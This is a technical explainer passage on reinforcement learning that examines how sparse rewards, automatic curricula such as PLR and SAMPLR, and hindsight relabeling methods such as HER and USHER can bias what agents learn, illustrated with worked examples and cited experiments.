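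In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation with either a sparse or a dense reward. Both gave 100 for reaching the target. The sparse version also subtracted 1 per step, while the dense version gave feedback on the direction and size of each movement. The dense version therefore kept a large reward for success, unlike the distance rewards in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Training was slower with the sparse reward, but by the end both versions performed equally well. The result covers only five runs on one type of crystal.

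### When success almost never happens

Speed matters less if the agent eventually learns, but with some sparse rewards it may not. Vasan and colleagues found that the best early predictor of learning was how often an untrained policy reached the target by chance. They judged ten hits in 20,000 steps to be enough, and they set the time limit for each attempt on four real robots accordingly, without changing the reward. The robots learned from camera images within two to three hours.

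*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that training can barely help when the starting success rate is too low. The researchers trained video-generating models to solve puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it started at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%. The researchers recommend partial credit for such cases, so that the model receives useful feedback before it can solve whole puzzles.

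The effect can also depend on the model. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained language models to put parts of a document back in order. Rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as partial credit for one Llama model, but it did clearly worse for a Qwen model. The scores came from a separate test of how well models handle long texts, so they measure how useful the training was more than how faithfully the models learned the original task.

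In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of why sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. Their agent must learn to output a number close to a target. Under a dense reward, the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target, while under a sparse reward the agent earns almost nothing unless its output is already close.

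In the dense case, the time needed to learn grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so starting ten times farther away adds only a fixed amount. In the simplest sparse case, it grows roughly as

exp(d²/2) / d²

where d is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target, which includes the range the agent covers by exploring. Moving the start from four widths away to six makes learning take thousands of times as long. Curricula therefore made little difference in the dense case but could be necessary in the sparse one.

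The model also shows how an agent can learn to give up. If the reward includes a penalty for effort, hitting the target and doing almost nothing can both be locally best strategies. An agent that rarely hits the target mostly experiences the penalty, so it drifts towards doing nothing. The arm that learned not to touch the box behaved similarly, but here the success reward is sparse and no one has added a bonus for progress. Vastola and colleagues found that useful curricula, which changed how much the agent explored or how widely its inputs varied, could make rewards more frequent and steer the agent away from giving up.

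## Does a curriculum change what the agent is asked to do?

A theorem specifies which shaping bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. A similar result holds for curricula and takes only a few lines to derive.

### When the mix of tasks makes no difference

Training maximises the sum over all tasks of p(c) · V(π; c), where p(c) is the frequency of task c in training and V(π; c) is the policy's expected return on it. If a single policy is optimal on every task, it maximises this sum whatever the weights p(c) are. If every task the agent will meet in use also has a weight above zero, then any policy that is suboptimal on one of those tasks has a lower sum. The best policies in training are therefore also the best in use, and the exact weights don't matter.

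Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, rely on this result for starting positions. They note that a policy that is optimal under one distribution of starting states is also optimal under any other with the same support (the set of cases with a probability above zero). Jiang and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the mix is harmless if the agent's experience so far reveals which level it is in and if training and deployment have the same support. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four conditions:

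- The agent can tell which task it faces before this affects what it should do.
- The curriculum includes every task that the agent will meet in deployment.
- The policy can represent a best response to all of these tasks at once.
- Training actually finds the best policy.

The hollow and solid blocks looked identical, which broke the first condition, so the best grip depended on whether more than three quarters of the blocks were hollow. If the arm could detect which kind of block it faced, it would use the fast grip for hollow blocks and the slow one for solid blocks, and that policy would be best for any mix of the two.

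Removing the second condition is worse. If all the training blocks are hollow, how the arm handles solid ones doesn't affect the trained objective, so a policy that drops every solid block can still be optimal.

The third condition fails if the arm can detect the difference but its controller has only one grip setting. That setting has to be a compromise, so the three-quarters threshold applies again. A neural network that is too small for the range of tasks has the same problem, though less obviously.

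The fourth condition never holds exactly, but we can bound the damage. Suppose that the first three conditions hold and that training stops when the policy's average return is ε below the best. Its shortfall in deployment is then at most ε times the largest ratio of a task's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. If solid blocks make up 2% of the blocks in training but 50% in deployment, this ratio is 25. A policy that falls 0.01 short in training could then fall 0.25 short in deployment, because all of its errors may be on solid blocks.

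Real training runs often end far from the best policy. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) benchmarked 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. The terrain varied in eight ways, including slopes, stairs and trenches, and a robot succeeded if it covered a set distance without falling. On the Go1 robot, policies trained on the full range of terrain solved 34.9% of a set of mild random levels, while policies trained only on even milder levels solved 61.6%. The full range includes the mild levels, but random sampling rarely produces them.

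If training had been complete and the policies had been able to see the terrain, practising on the full range should have done at least as well. But they couldn't see it, so a cautious gait learned on rough ground may have made them perform worse on mild ground. Incomplete training could also explain the result, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

### The apple and the banana

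*Covariate shift* is a mismatch between the inputs a system receives in training and those it receives in use. Jiang and colleagues call the mismatch that a curriculum creates *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. They show that, if the same situations are possible in training and in use, this shift changes the best policy only when it affects something the agent can't work out from its experience, such as whether an invisible patch of ice lies ahead.

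Their simplest test is a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and then eats either an apple or a banana. One of the fruits is correct in each level, but the agent can't tell which. A correct apple is worth 3 and a correct banana is worth 10, and the wrong fruit is worth nothing. The apple is correct with probability 0.7. Ignoring the difficulty of reaching the last room, the two simplest policies earn:

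always apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

always banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

So the agent should always eat the banana, even though the banana is usually wrong. If q is the probability that the apple is correct, the apple is the better choice when 3q > 10(1 − q), or q > 10/13 ≈ 0.77.

Now suppose a curriculum makes the apple correct in 80% of levels. In training, always eating the apple earns 2.4 and always eating the banana earns 2.0, so a perfect learning algorithm produces an agent that eats apples. In use, that agent earns 2.1 instead of 3.0. The curriculum did not change the reward function, and every reward the agent received in training was correct for the level it was in.

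The curriculum that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2022 was less steady than this. It used prioritized level replay (PLR), which generates random levels and replays those with high estimated regret. Regret is how far the policy's return in a level falls short of the best achievable there. If the agent always eats bananas, it has no regret in levels where bananas are correct and a regret of 3 in levels where apples are, so PLR replays the apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret in banana levels is 10, so PLR goes back to replaying those. The correct fruit therefore kept changing during training, and PLR gave the worst results of the methods tested. Sampling levels at random kept the right mix of fruit, but the agent struggled to get through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at around 1.0.

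Jiang and colleagues fixed this easily here by letting PLR choose the layout of the rooms but drawing the correct fruit from the real distribution each time, a method they call naive grounding. The agent then benefited from a curriculum for crossing rooms, and it settled on choosing the banana.

A curriculum can also break the link between what the agent sees and what earns a reward. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example based on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. At every step, a hidden variable makes the box yellow with probability 1/4 and blue with probability 3/4. Pushing the box into the goal earns 10 if the hidden variable is in its yellow state and −10 if in its blue state. In the original game, the colour reveals the hidden variable, so the agent should wait until the box is yellow and then push.

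A designer might simplify the game by fixing the colour to yellow. But this only paints the box, because the hidden variable still changes and still determines the reward. Pushing a yellow box now earns

1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−10) = −5

on average, so the agent learns never to push. Li and colleagues applied four existing curriculum generators that fixed the colour in this way, and none of the resulting agents learned to push the yellow box to the goal.

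Starting the box closer to the goal is safe in the same game. Li and colleagues derive a general test for such changes from a diagram of which variables in the environment affect which others. Roughly, changing a variable is safe if, once the agent's observations and action are known, the change gives no further information about later rewards. Moving the box passes because the agent can see where it is, but painting it fails because the agent can't tell a box painted yellow from a truly yellow one. To use the test, the designer must know how the variables are connected, but not exactly how strongly.

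### Less ice instead of more

Jiang and colleagues also ran their icy-road example as an experiment. A simulated car raced around tracks on which any tile could have black ice, which made braking and accelerating impossible. The car's camera images didn't show the ice. In the real distribution, each tile had only about a 6% chance of ice on average. After training on random tracks, the policies drove copies of Formula 1 circuits, where covering more of the track, and covering it faster, earned a higher return. The table gives the average return over ten runs.

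| Ice on the test tracks | Random sampling | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

PLR without grounding scored lowest in every row. On the real distribution, it scored 38 below random sampling, but this is weak evidence because the gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error. It scored 75 below its grounded version, a much clearer gap of more than three standard errors.

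In the original example, the curriculum showed the car too much ice, but in the experiment, cars trained with PLR met less ice than those trained on random tracks. Jiang and colleagues think this is because a good driver can earn far more on a dry track, so an imperfect driver can fall further short of the best possible reward there, which makes its regret higher. If so, the bias came from how the reward was scaled, which made the direction of the bias hard to predict. They had expected PLR's policies to be either too pessimistic or too optimistic about ice, but did not say which.

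### Learning from outcomes that didn't happen

Naive grounding gave the best result on the real distribution, but it doesn't let the curriculum control the ice. The car rarely practices on ice in training, and at 40% ice it did no better than with random sampling. Jiang and colleagues wanted a curriculum that could train the car on more ice without teaching it that ice is common.

Their method, sample-matched PLR (SAMPLR), separates where the agent goes from what it learns there. Suppose that the curriculum has chosen a very icy track and the car is approaching a bend:

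1. The policy picks an action, based on what it has observed so far.
2. The algorithm works out how likely ice is on the track, given the car's experience so far and the real frequency of ice.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, redraws the ice from those probabilities, and carries out the action.
4. The policy learns from the reward and the next state in the second simulator, while the car continues on the original icy track.

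Jiang and colleagues call the outcome in the second simulator a *fictitious transition*. The car skids and gets into other awkward positions more often than it would on real roads, but in the outcomes it learns from, ice is as likely as it would be in reality. In the experiment, SAMPLR matched naive grounding on the real distribution and scored 195 at 40% ice, while the other methods scored between 43 and 95.

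They also prove that once the teaching algorithm and the agent reach an equilibrium, the agent's policy is close to optimal in every level, judged by the real probabilities. Training on random samples from the real distribution only makes the policy close to optimal on average, so it can still make large errors in rare levels.

SAMPLR's repair assumes that the simulator can return to any exact state. A real car can't be reset this way, though most training takes place in simulation anyway. The repair also assumes that the designer knows the real distribution of the hidden information, or can estimate it from samples. This is reasonable for card games and perhaps for ice, but a designer who gets the frequency of ice wrong will train the car for the wrong road conditions. The distribution is part of the designer's intent, and SAMPLR needs it as an input, just as a learning algorithm needs a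 reward.

### What the teacher is trying to maximise

An automatic curriculum needs a rule for choosing levels. Researchers often describe the algorithm that applies this rule as a teacher and the agent as its student, and they call the field *unsupervised environment design*. The teacher has its own objective, which someone has to write and which can go wrong in the same ways as a reward.

One simple way to try to make the student robust is to have the teacher choose the levels where the student earns the lowest return. But no level gives a lower return than an impossible one, so for the robot arm, this teacher would keep placing the block out of reach.

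Regret solves this problem in principle. If nobody can reach the block, the best achievable return is zero, so the student has no regret. The student also has no regret on a level it has already mastered, which leaves levels that are possible but that it does badly on. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory, in which the teacher maximises regret and the student minimises it. At equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing, the student has a minimax regret policy, one that makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose the same objective to guard against goals that only resemble the intended one.

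But minimizing worst-case regret can lower the expected return on the real mix of tasks. In the fruit game, always eating the banana has a worst-case regret of 3. A student that eats the banana with probability 10/13 and the apple with probability 3/13 reduces this to 30/13, or about 2.3, in both kinds of level. This is the minimax regret policy, and on the real mix it earns about 2.8 instead of 3.0. A designer who doesn't know the real mix may well accept that loss in exchange for a lower worst-case regret, but one who does know it would be giving up return to protect against mixes that won't occur.

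Even when regret is calculated exactly, a teacher that maximises it can concentrate on levels where the student has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look the same but have the goal on opposite sides. The student earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way, so it can only guess, and its regret is 1 on average. No ordinary maze in the example can have a regret above 0.9. The teacher will therefore end up choosing only the T-mazes, and the student may never learn to solve ordinary ones.

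Beukman and colleagues tested this with a game in which one of 64 levers was correct. The student could see the answer in some levels but not in others, where the rewards were ten times as large. PLR, which used exact regret in this test, trained the student almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the student failed to use the answer when it was visible. Their own method trains the student on the levels with the highest regret until it has learned what it can from them. It then sets aside those levels, along with any that look the same, and repeats the process on the rest. Students trained this way always pulled the correct lever when they could see the answer.

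This breaks the second of the four conditions, because the teacher almost stops presenting ordinary levels. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to expose the problem, and they note that it hasn't been serious in earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is partly because those benchmarks measured regret inaccurately.

### Regret is hard to measure

Teachers estimate regret because computing it exactly requires knowing the best achievable return in each level. A designer who knew how to achieve that return would have little need to train an agent.

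PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains two students, a protagonist and an antagonist. Its teacher generates levels that maximise the gap between the antagonist's best return and the protagonist's average return. The antagonist stands in for the best possible policy. The teacher can also widen the gap by finding levels that happen to suit the antagonist, even if they are useless as practice. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, found that this often happened in car racing, where PAIRED produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, PAIRED was among the best methods on only one of the five robots.

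PLR trains only one agent. It can score a level by how much better the agent did than it had predicted, or by how far the agent's predictions fall below the highest return it has earned there. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both scores on a robot navigation task, using 2,500 levels spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Neither score reliably picked out the levels the agent solved only some of the time. Overall, the scores tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so much of the training went on levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions were poor because it could see only part of its surroundings.

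They also tested a score close to true regret, the agent's failure rate on levels they knew to be solvable. This worked well, but it worked badly when unsolvable levels were included, because the agent fails most often on those. So the main advantage of regret over low return depends on knowing which levels are solvable.

Their alternative is to choose levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. This score is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest if it succeeds half the time. Agents trained this way were more robust than those trained with the regret estimates in all four test domains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score, on the grounds that exact regret still cannot be computed in complex environments.

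Learnability is another proxy, though. An agent that guesses in the T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze keeps the highest possible learnability score indefinitely. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks that have no randomness and end in either success or failure.

The choice of teacher also affects which situations the agent learns to handle well. Gilewicz and colleagues trained the Go1 robot either only on very easy terrain or with a curriculum that raised the difficulty as the robot improved. Success rates on the mild random levels were almost the same, at 61.6% and 62.3%. On stairs, trenches and other structured terrain that no method had trained on, they were 38.6% and 45.8%. For three of the five robots, the best method on the random levels wasn't the best on the structured terrain. A designer who picks a curriculum by its score on random levels may pick the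 wrong one for a building with stairs.

### Ending on the real task

Many curricula avoid part of the problem by ending with the real task, so the agent finishes training on the objective the designer wants, whatever the earlier stages were.

Florensa and colleagues' method works backwards from the goal. To teach an arm to put a ring on a peg, it starts with the ring already in place. Short random movements produce new starting positions nearby, and the arm trains from these. The algorithm keeps the positions from which the arm succeeds sometimes but not always, makes more random movements from there, and repeats, so the starting positions gradually spread outwards. The method needs one example of the finished state and a simulator that can start from any position, but no demonstrations or rewards for progress.

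This curriculum meets the first condition if the arm can observe where everything is. The second is harder to guarantee, because random movements have to lead from the finished state to every starting position that matters. If a block can fall off a table and the arm can't pick it up from the floor, a search that begins with the block on the shelf may produce starting positions on the floor, but the arm can't succeed from any of them. Training may also stop before the curriculum reaches positions far from the finished state.

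Other methods give the teacher an objective that brings training back to the real task. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a family of curricula that, at each stage, consider the task distributions on which the agent performs well enough and choose the one closest to the target. As the agent improves, the chosen distribution moves towards the target. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in its version, the training distribution eventually matches the target unless the agent never meets the required standard. A curriculum that gets stuck leaves the agent training on easier tasks than the real one, but the designer can detect this by comparing the two distributions.

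Once the curriculum reaches the real task, the algorithm maximises the real objective, but the agent still starts that stage with whatever it learned earlier. If several policies are equally good on the real task, the early stages can determine which one the agent ends up with. They can also leave it with a worse policy that small improvements don't fix. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) allows for this in a theorem that bounds how far the final policy falls short. The bound includes a term for the differences between the best values in the earlier stages and those in the final task. It only limits how large the loss can be, so experiments are needed to show whether early stages do harm.

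### Whether early training leaves a mark

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that training an agent too heavily on its first experiences could ruin all its later learning. The agent still collected data good enough to learn from but couldn't make use of it, so the damage was in the network. Later research has looked for more specific causes than overfitting to early data. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal representations that lose their variety.

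*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that a long period of early training on one kind of data could make it harder for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to fit another kind later, with larger models less affected. Those models weren't learning from rewards, so the result may not carry over to curricula for agents.

In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in curricula directly. They used Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks that come in small, medium and large versions. In one experiment, agents trained with PLR on small tasks, then medium ones, then small ones again. The researchers tested them throughout on a separate set of medium tasks. An ordinary agent lost much of what it had gained in the medium stage once it returned to small tasks. A second agent kept more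 of its gains. The researchers had limited the size of its network's weights and had it predict returns as a distribution over categories instead of a single number.

So the latest stage can also overwrite earlier ones, which is a practical reason to finish on the real task. The experiment can't separate forgetting from a loss of the ability to learn, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues make no firm claim about the cause. Their evidence also comes from one collection of tasks and one learning algorithm. All of this work measures how well the agent performs. An agent that does badly after an unhelpful early stage may have failed to learn the designer's task without learning a different one.

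The same study found that the agent partly determines its own curriculum. Obando-Ceron and colleagues left PLR's rule unchanged, but stabilising the agent changed the scores PLR gave to levels, and therefore which levels it replayed. With ordinary agents on the large tasks, PLR kept prioritising levels that the agents rarely solved and seemed unable to learn from. A designer therefore can't tell from an adaptive curriculum's code what it is training for, and has to record which levels the agent practised on.

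## Does relabeling failed attempts change the goal?

Unlike a curriculum, which sets the task before the agent acts, relabeling sets it once the outcome is known. This can bias what the agent learns even if the reward is correct.

### How one attempt gets two goals

Hindsight experience replay (HER) keeps past steps in a store called a replay buffer. With the method that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, an episode with the robot arm might go like this:

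1. The algorithm draws a starting state and a goal, here the shelf. This is the commanded goal.
2. The arm tries to reach the commanded goal until time runs out. Suppose it drops the block on the left corner of the table.
3. The algorithm stores every step with the commanded goal and the reward for that goal, which is 0 throughout.
4. It picks a substitute goal from what happened in the episode, here the left corner, and computes the rewards again for that goal. The last step now earns 1.
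5. It stores this second version next to the first.
6. It draws random steps from the buffer and uses them to update its estimates.

The last step needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from the actions of another. The arm was trying to reach the shelf, so it didn't act as a policy aiming for the corner would. But the goal affects only what the arm does, not how the block falls, so the same record can teach the agent about either goal. With Q-learning, the error for a relabeled step is

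r(s′, g′) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g′) − Q(s, a, g′)

where g′ is the substitute goal and s′ is the state that followed action a. This is the usual Q-learning error with a goal added to each term.

HER does not change the reward function and applies it correctly to the new goal, so any bias from relabeling must come from how goals are assigned to attempts.

### Why lucky outcomes look better than they are

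The Q-learning update should average over everything that could follow an action. For a substitute goal, though, it averages only over what followed when the agent went on to reach that goal. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the relation between the two averages. Leaving out some of their notation, it is

P(s′ | s, a, g′) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g′ | s′) / P(g′ | s, a)

where P(g′ | s′) is the probability that HER will choose g′ as a substitute after the agent reaches s′, and P(g′ | s, a) is the same probability before the outcome of the action is known. Outcomes that make g′ more likely get too much weight, and outcomes that rule it out get none. Schramm and colleagues call this a survivorship bias. If a random event can stop a robot from reaching a goal, that goal appears as a substitute only when the event didn't happen.

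In a deterministic environment, each action has one possible outcome, so knowing which goal the agent later reached doesn't change the average outcome. Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning if the environment is deterministic and every target state is reachable from every starting state. Relabeling then changes only how much weight the algorithm gives to errors on each goal, much as a curriculum changes the weight of each task.

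They also show how to build a counterexample from any finite environment with several goals. They add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. For every goal, HER overestimates the value of this action in every state where the agent can still move. In their experiments with the added action, HER learned to choose it every time.

### An example with ten rooms

Suppose an agent must go to one of ten rooms, chosen at random for each episode. It earns a reward of 1 when it first arrives, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can walk, which always takes three steps and is worth 0.9² = 0.81, or jump, which takes one step but leaves it stuck in a random room. The jump reaches the right room with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.1, and the agent should walk.

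Now suppose that four of every five goals in the buffer are substitutes, and look at all the stored jumps with room 7 as their goal. In one fifth of them, room 7 was the commanded goal, and 10% of these succeeded. In the other four fifths, room 7 became the goal because the agent landed there, so all of these count as successes. The jump's score is therefore

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82

The walk still scores 0.81, because it always reaches the room it aims for. HER therefore ranks the jump above the walk, even though the jump fails nine times in ten. More experience doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

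The share of substitute goals determines whether the bias changes the agent's choice. If that share is ρ, the jump scores 0.1 + 0.9ρ, which exceeds the walk's 0.81 once ρ is above about 79%. With one substitute for each original goal, the jump scores 0.55, which is far above its true value of 0.1 but still below the walk's score. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results with four or eight substitutes per original goal, or shares of 80% and 89%. Relabeling was safe for their simulated arm, but a designer who copies these settings into a less predictable environment could get an agent that makes the wrong choice.

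A little randomness may do no harm. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved a policy from the simulator to a real arm, it succeeded in only two of five trials, because it wasn't robust to small errors in the box's estimated position. They retrained it, still using HER, with about a centimetre of random noise added to its observations, and it succeeded in all five. In Schramm and colleagues' tests with a simulated car, HER also did well when the noise was low, but overestimated its returns more as the noise increased.

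Hidden information can have the same effect as randomness. If the arm can't tell hollow blocks from solid ones, the same grip sometimes works and sometimes fails, even if the simulator is deterministic. Relabeling then makes both grips look more reliable than they are, especially the riskier one.

### Putting the failures back

Blier and Ollivier propose a method that avoids choosing goals based on outcomes. It treats each state the agent visits as reaching the goal that state satisfies, and calculates how much this adds to the value estimates. To pass value back to earlier states, it draws goals independently of what happened in the episode. In the ten-room example, nine out of ten of those goals would be rooms that the jump missed, so the estimates would take the failures into account.

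Their method is unbiased even in random environments, but its estimates vary more than HER's. It succeeded in a test environment with the jump-and-freeze action, where HER failed, and on a simple task in which an arm reached for a target. It couldn't learn to push a box with the arm, but HER could.

USHER keeps HER's substitute goals but corrects their weights. Reducing the weight of lucky successes isn't enough, because a jump that misses room 7 never gets room 7 as a substitute goal. Schramm and colleagues therefore draw a fraction α of the non-original goals at random from all possible goals. They then multiply the contribution of each step by

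W = P(g | s, a) / [α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′)]

This is a form of *importance weighting*, which corrects for a sample that contains too many of some cases and too few of others.

In the ten-room example, with the original goals left out and α set to 0.5, 55% of the jumps with room 7 as their goal landed there and 45% landed elsewhere. Each success gets a weight of 0.1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.18, and each failure gets a weight of 0.1/0.05 = 2. After weighting, successes make up 0.55 × 0.18 ≈ 0.1 of the total and failures make up 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, so the jump's score is again 0.1, the correct value.

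Schramm and colleagues tested USHER on several tasks with random outcomes. In one, a robot could take a short route through an area with a 75% chance of disabling it, or a longer route with no risk. The robot took the short route when trained with HER and the long one when trained with USHER. In another, a simulated car trained with HER ran a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. In a ball-throwing task with a 50% chance of wind, the robot hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. The two methods did equally well on deterministic robot-arm tasks.

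The USHER paper also tested a wheeled robot whose shortest route was sometimes blocked. In simulation, the robot trained with HER kept driving into the obstacle and succeeded about half the time. The one trained with USHER hit the obstacle once, then went around it, and succeeded almost every time. On a physical robot, USHER reached six of ten goals and HER reached four. The physical result is weak evidence because there were few trials and the robot only repeated action sequences produced in simulation.

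USHER needs about 2.5 times as many neural network evaluations per update as HER, though simulation took most of the training time in these experiments. It also has to learn the probabilities used to calculate its weights, and very large weights can make training unstable. Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by limiting the weights to between about 0.77 and 1.3. Limits this tight bring back some of the bias. In the version of the ten-room example with α at 0.5, they would give the jump a score of about 0.42 instead of 0.1, although the walk would still score higher.

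The guarantee also assumes that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task broke this assumption because the wind stayed the same throughout each episode and the robot couldn't observe it. USHER still beat HER there, but it underestimated its own returns.

### Where the designer's choices now sit

Even without hindsight bias, relabeling depends on what the designer counts as reaching a goal. HER needs a map that takes any state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' arm tasks, the state includes the position, rotation and speed of every object and the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, but the map keeps only the position of the object the arm has to move. A block thrown into the corner and a block set down there gently therefore count equally as reaching the corner. If neither the map nor the reward includes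 force or breakage, the agent is not penalized for using too much force or breaking the block.

A sparse reward without relabeling also ignores how the block gets to the shelf, so the fault is in the written reward, and relabeling neither causes nor fixes it. If the designer adds a penalty for breakage, HER keeps the penalty because it recomputes the reward for each substitute goal. An attempt that breaks the block on the way to the corner then earns the reward for reaching the corner, minus the penalty.

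But relabeling limits how the designer can close the gap. Suppose she changes the success test so that a fast-moving block doesn't count as having arrived anywhere. HER's map should return a goal that each state satisfies, but states with a fast-moving block now satisfy none. She could instead put a penalty in the reward or make speed part of the goal, such as "in the left corner and at rest". Schramm and colleagues describe a map that includes speed in the goal, for a mobile robot that must stop at its destination. An attempt that arrives too fast is then relabeled as a success at arriving fast, a goal the designer never has to command. But each extra property makes the space of goals larger, and the agent spends some of its training on goals nobody wants.

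The timing of the success test also matters. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, require an object to stay at its target, so sliding through it doesn't count as success. Their reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, so if the algorithm relabels an attempt with a point that the object slid through, the steps after that point still earn −1. If the episode ended at first contact, sliding through would earn the same reward as stopping. Wu and Chen consider only deterministic environments, to avoid hindsight bias.

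Relabeling can help the designer set the tolerance for success. Blier and Ollivier point out that in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of landing within ε of a given goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. In six dimensions, halving the tolerance makes success 64 times rarer. A designer who relies on lucky successes to get training started may therefore have to accept a looser tolerance than she wants. With relabeling, the substitute goal is exactly what the agent achieved, so the attempt succeeds however strict the tolerance is. She can then base the tolerance on what the task needs instead of on what an untrained arm can hit.

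The designer also chooses where substitute goals come from. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared using the episode's final state with sampling states from later in the episode, from anywhere in the episode, and from the whole of training. Sampling from later in the episode worked best, and was the only method that came close to solving the task of sliding a puck to a distant target. Using more than eight substitutes per original goal hurt performance, because too few transitions in the replay buffer kept their original goal.

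If training were perfect and the conditions of Blier and Ollivier's theorem held, this distribution wouldn't matter. In practice, errors can build up on goals that rarely appear, as they can with a curriculum. An arm that keeps dropping blocks on the table gets little practice at reaching the shelf. Adding goals can still help. HER improved learning even when every episode had the same commanded goal, and it learned faster when the commanded goals varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recommend training on several goals even if the designer cares about only one.

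### Copying relabeled successes

Some methods treat each relabeled attempt as a demonstration and train the policy to repeat the attempt's actions when given the substitute goal. They don't estimate the value of actions. In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that these methods are biased towards past experience and can produce suboptimal policies, citing 2022 work by Eysenbach and colleagues.

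For example, suppose the agent in the ten rooms starts by jumping half the time and walking half the time. Every attempt ends in some room, so relabeling turns every attempt into a success. Half of the attempts that end in room 7 are jumps, so an agent that copies them will jump half the time when told to go there. It will succeed in 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55% of episodes. Its new attempts will contain the same mix of jumps and walks, so another round of copying won't raise its success rate.

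This can happen without any randomness in the environment. If the agent takes a short route half the time and a long route otherwise, simple copying preserves both. HER with Q-learning would favour the short route, because discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more.

Simply copying every relabeled success also ignores any other terms in the reward. If the arm breaks a block while moving it to the corner, the policy still learns to repeat those actions, even if the written reward includes a large penalty for breakage. The copying causes this, since relabeling by itself preserves the penalty.

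Lei and colleagues supplement ordinary value learning with copying. Their method nudges the policy towards actions that reached substitute goals and towards actions that a slightly older version of the policy would take for other goals visited in the episode. They report that it needs fewer attempts to learn than earlier methods.

The analysis assumes that the agent can move between any two states that satisfy the same goal, and that these states are almost equally good starting points for reaching other goals. This is reasonable when the states differ only in which way a robot faces. It fails when goals specify only a block's position and the block may be broken, because a broken block and an intact one can then satisfy the same goal, but the arm can't put the broken one back together.

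### Choosing the task that best fits an attempt

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) treats relabeling as a version of this problem. The agent is given a family of tasks that can differ in more than the goal's location. In one family, the agent moves a point to a target while avoiding an obstacle and limiting the size of its movements. Six numbers describe each task: the coordinates of the target and obstacle, and two weights for the parts of the reward.

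After an attempt, the algorithm samples candidate tasks from the family and calculates how much reward the attempt would have earned on each. It then chooses the task on which the attempt ranks highest compared with earlier attempts. If the agent took a curved path, for example, the algorithm may choose a task with an obstacle inside the curve, where the detour would have been useful. HER can change the target but not the obstacle's position.

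Choosing the task with the highest reward would work badly, because some tasks give more reward than others whatever the agent does. In a test on 1,000 tasks, that rule recovered the original task's energy penalty poorly, while the ranking method came fairly close. Agents trained with the ranking method also performed better than those trained with HER on both tasks where the researchers could compare them.

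For the robot arm, a family like this could include a weight on force. A hard throw would then become a good example of a task where force hardly matters, rather than of placing a block. The designer would still have to think to include force and choose its weight when giving a command. The approach probably shares HER's vulnerability to luck, since it also chooses the task after seeing the outcome. Some methods for training language models similarly rewrite a prompt to fit the model's answer.

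### Goals that many states satisfy

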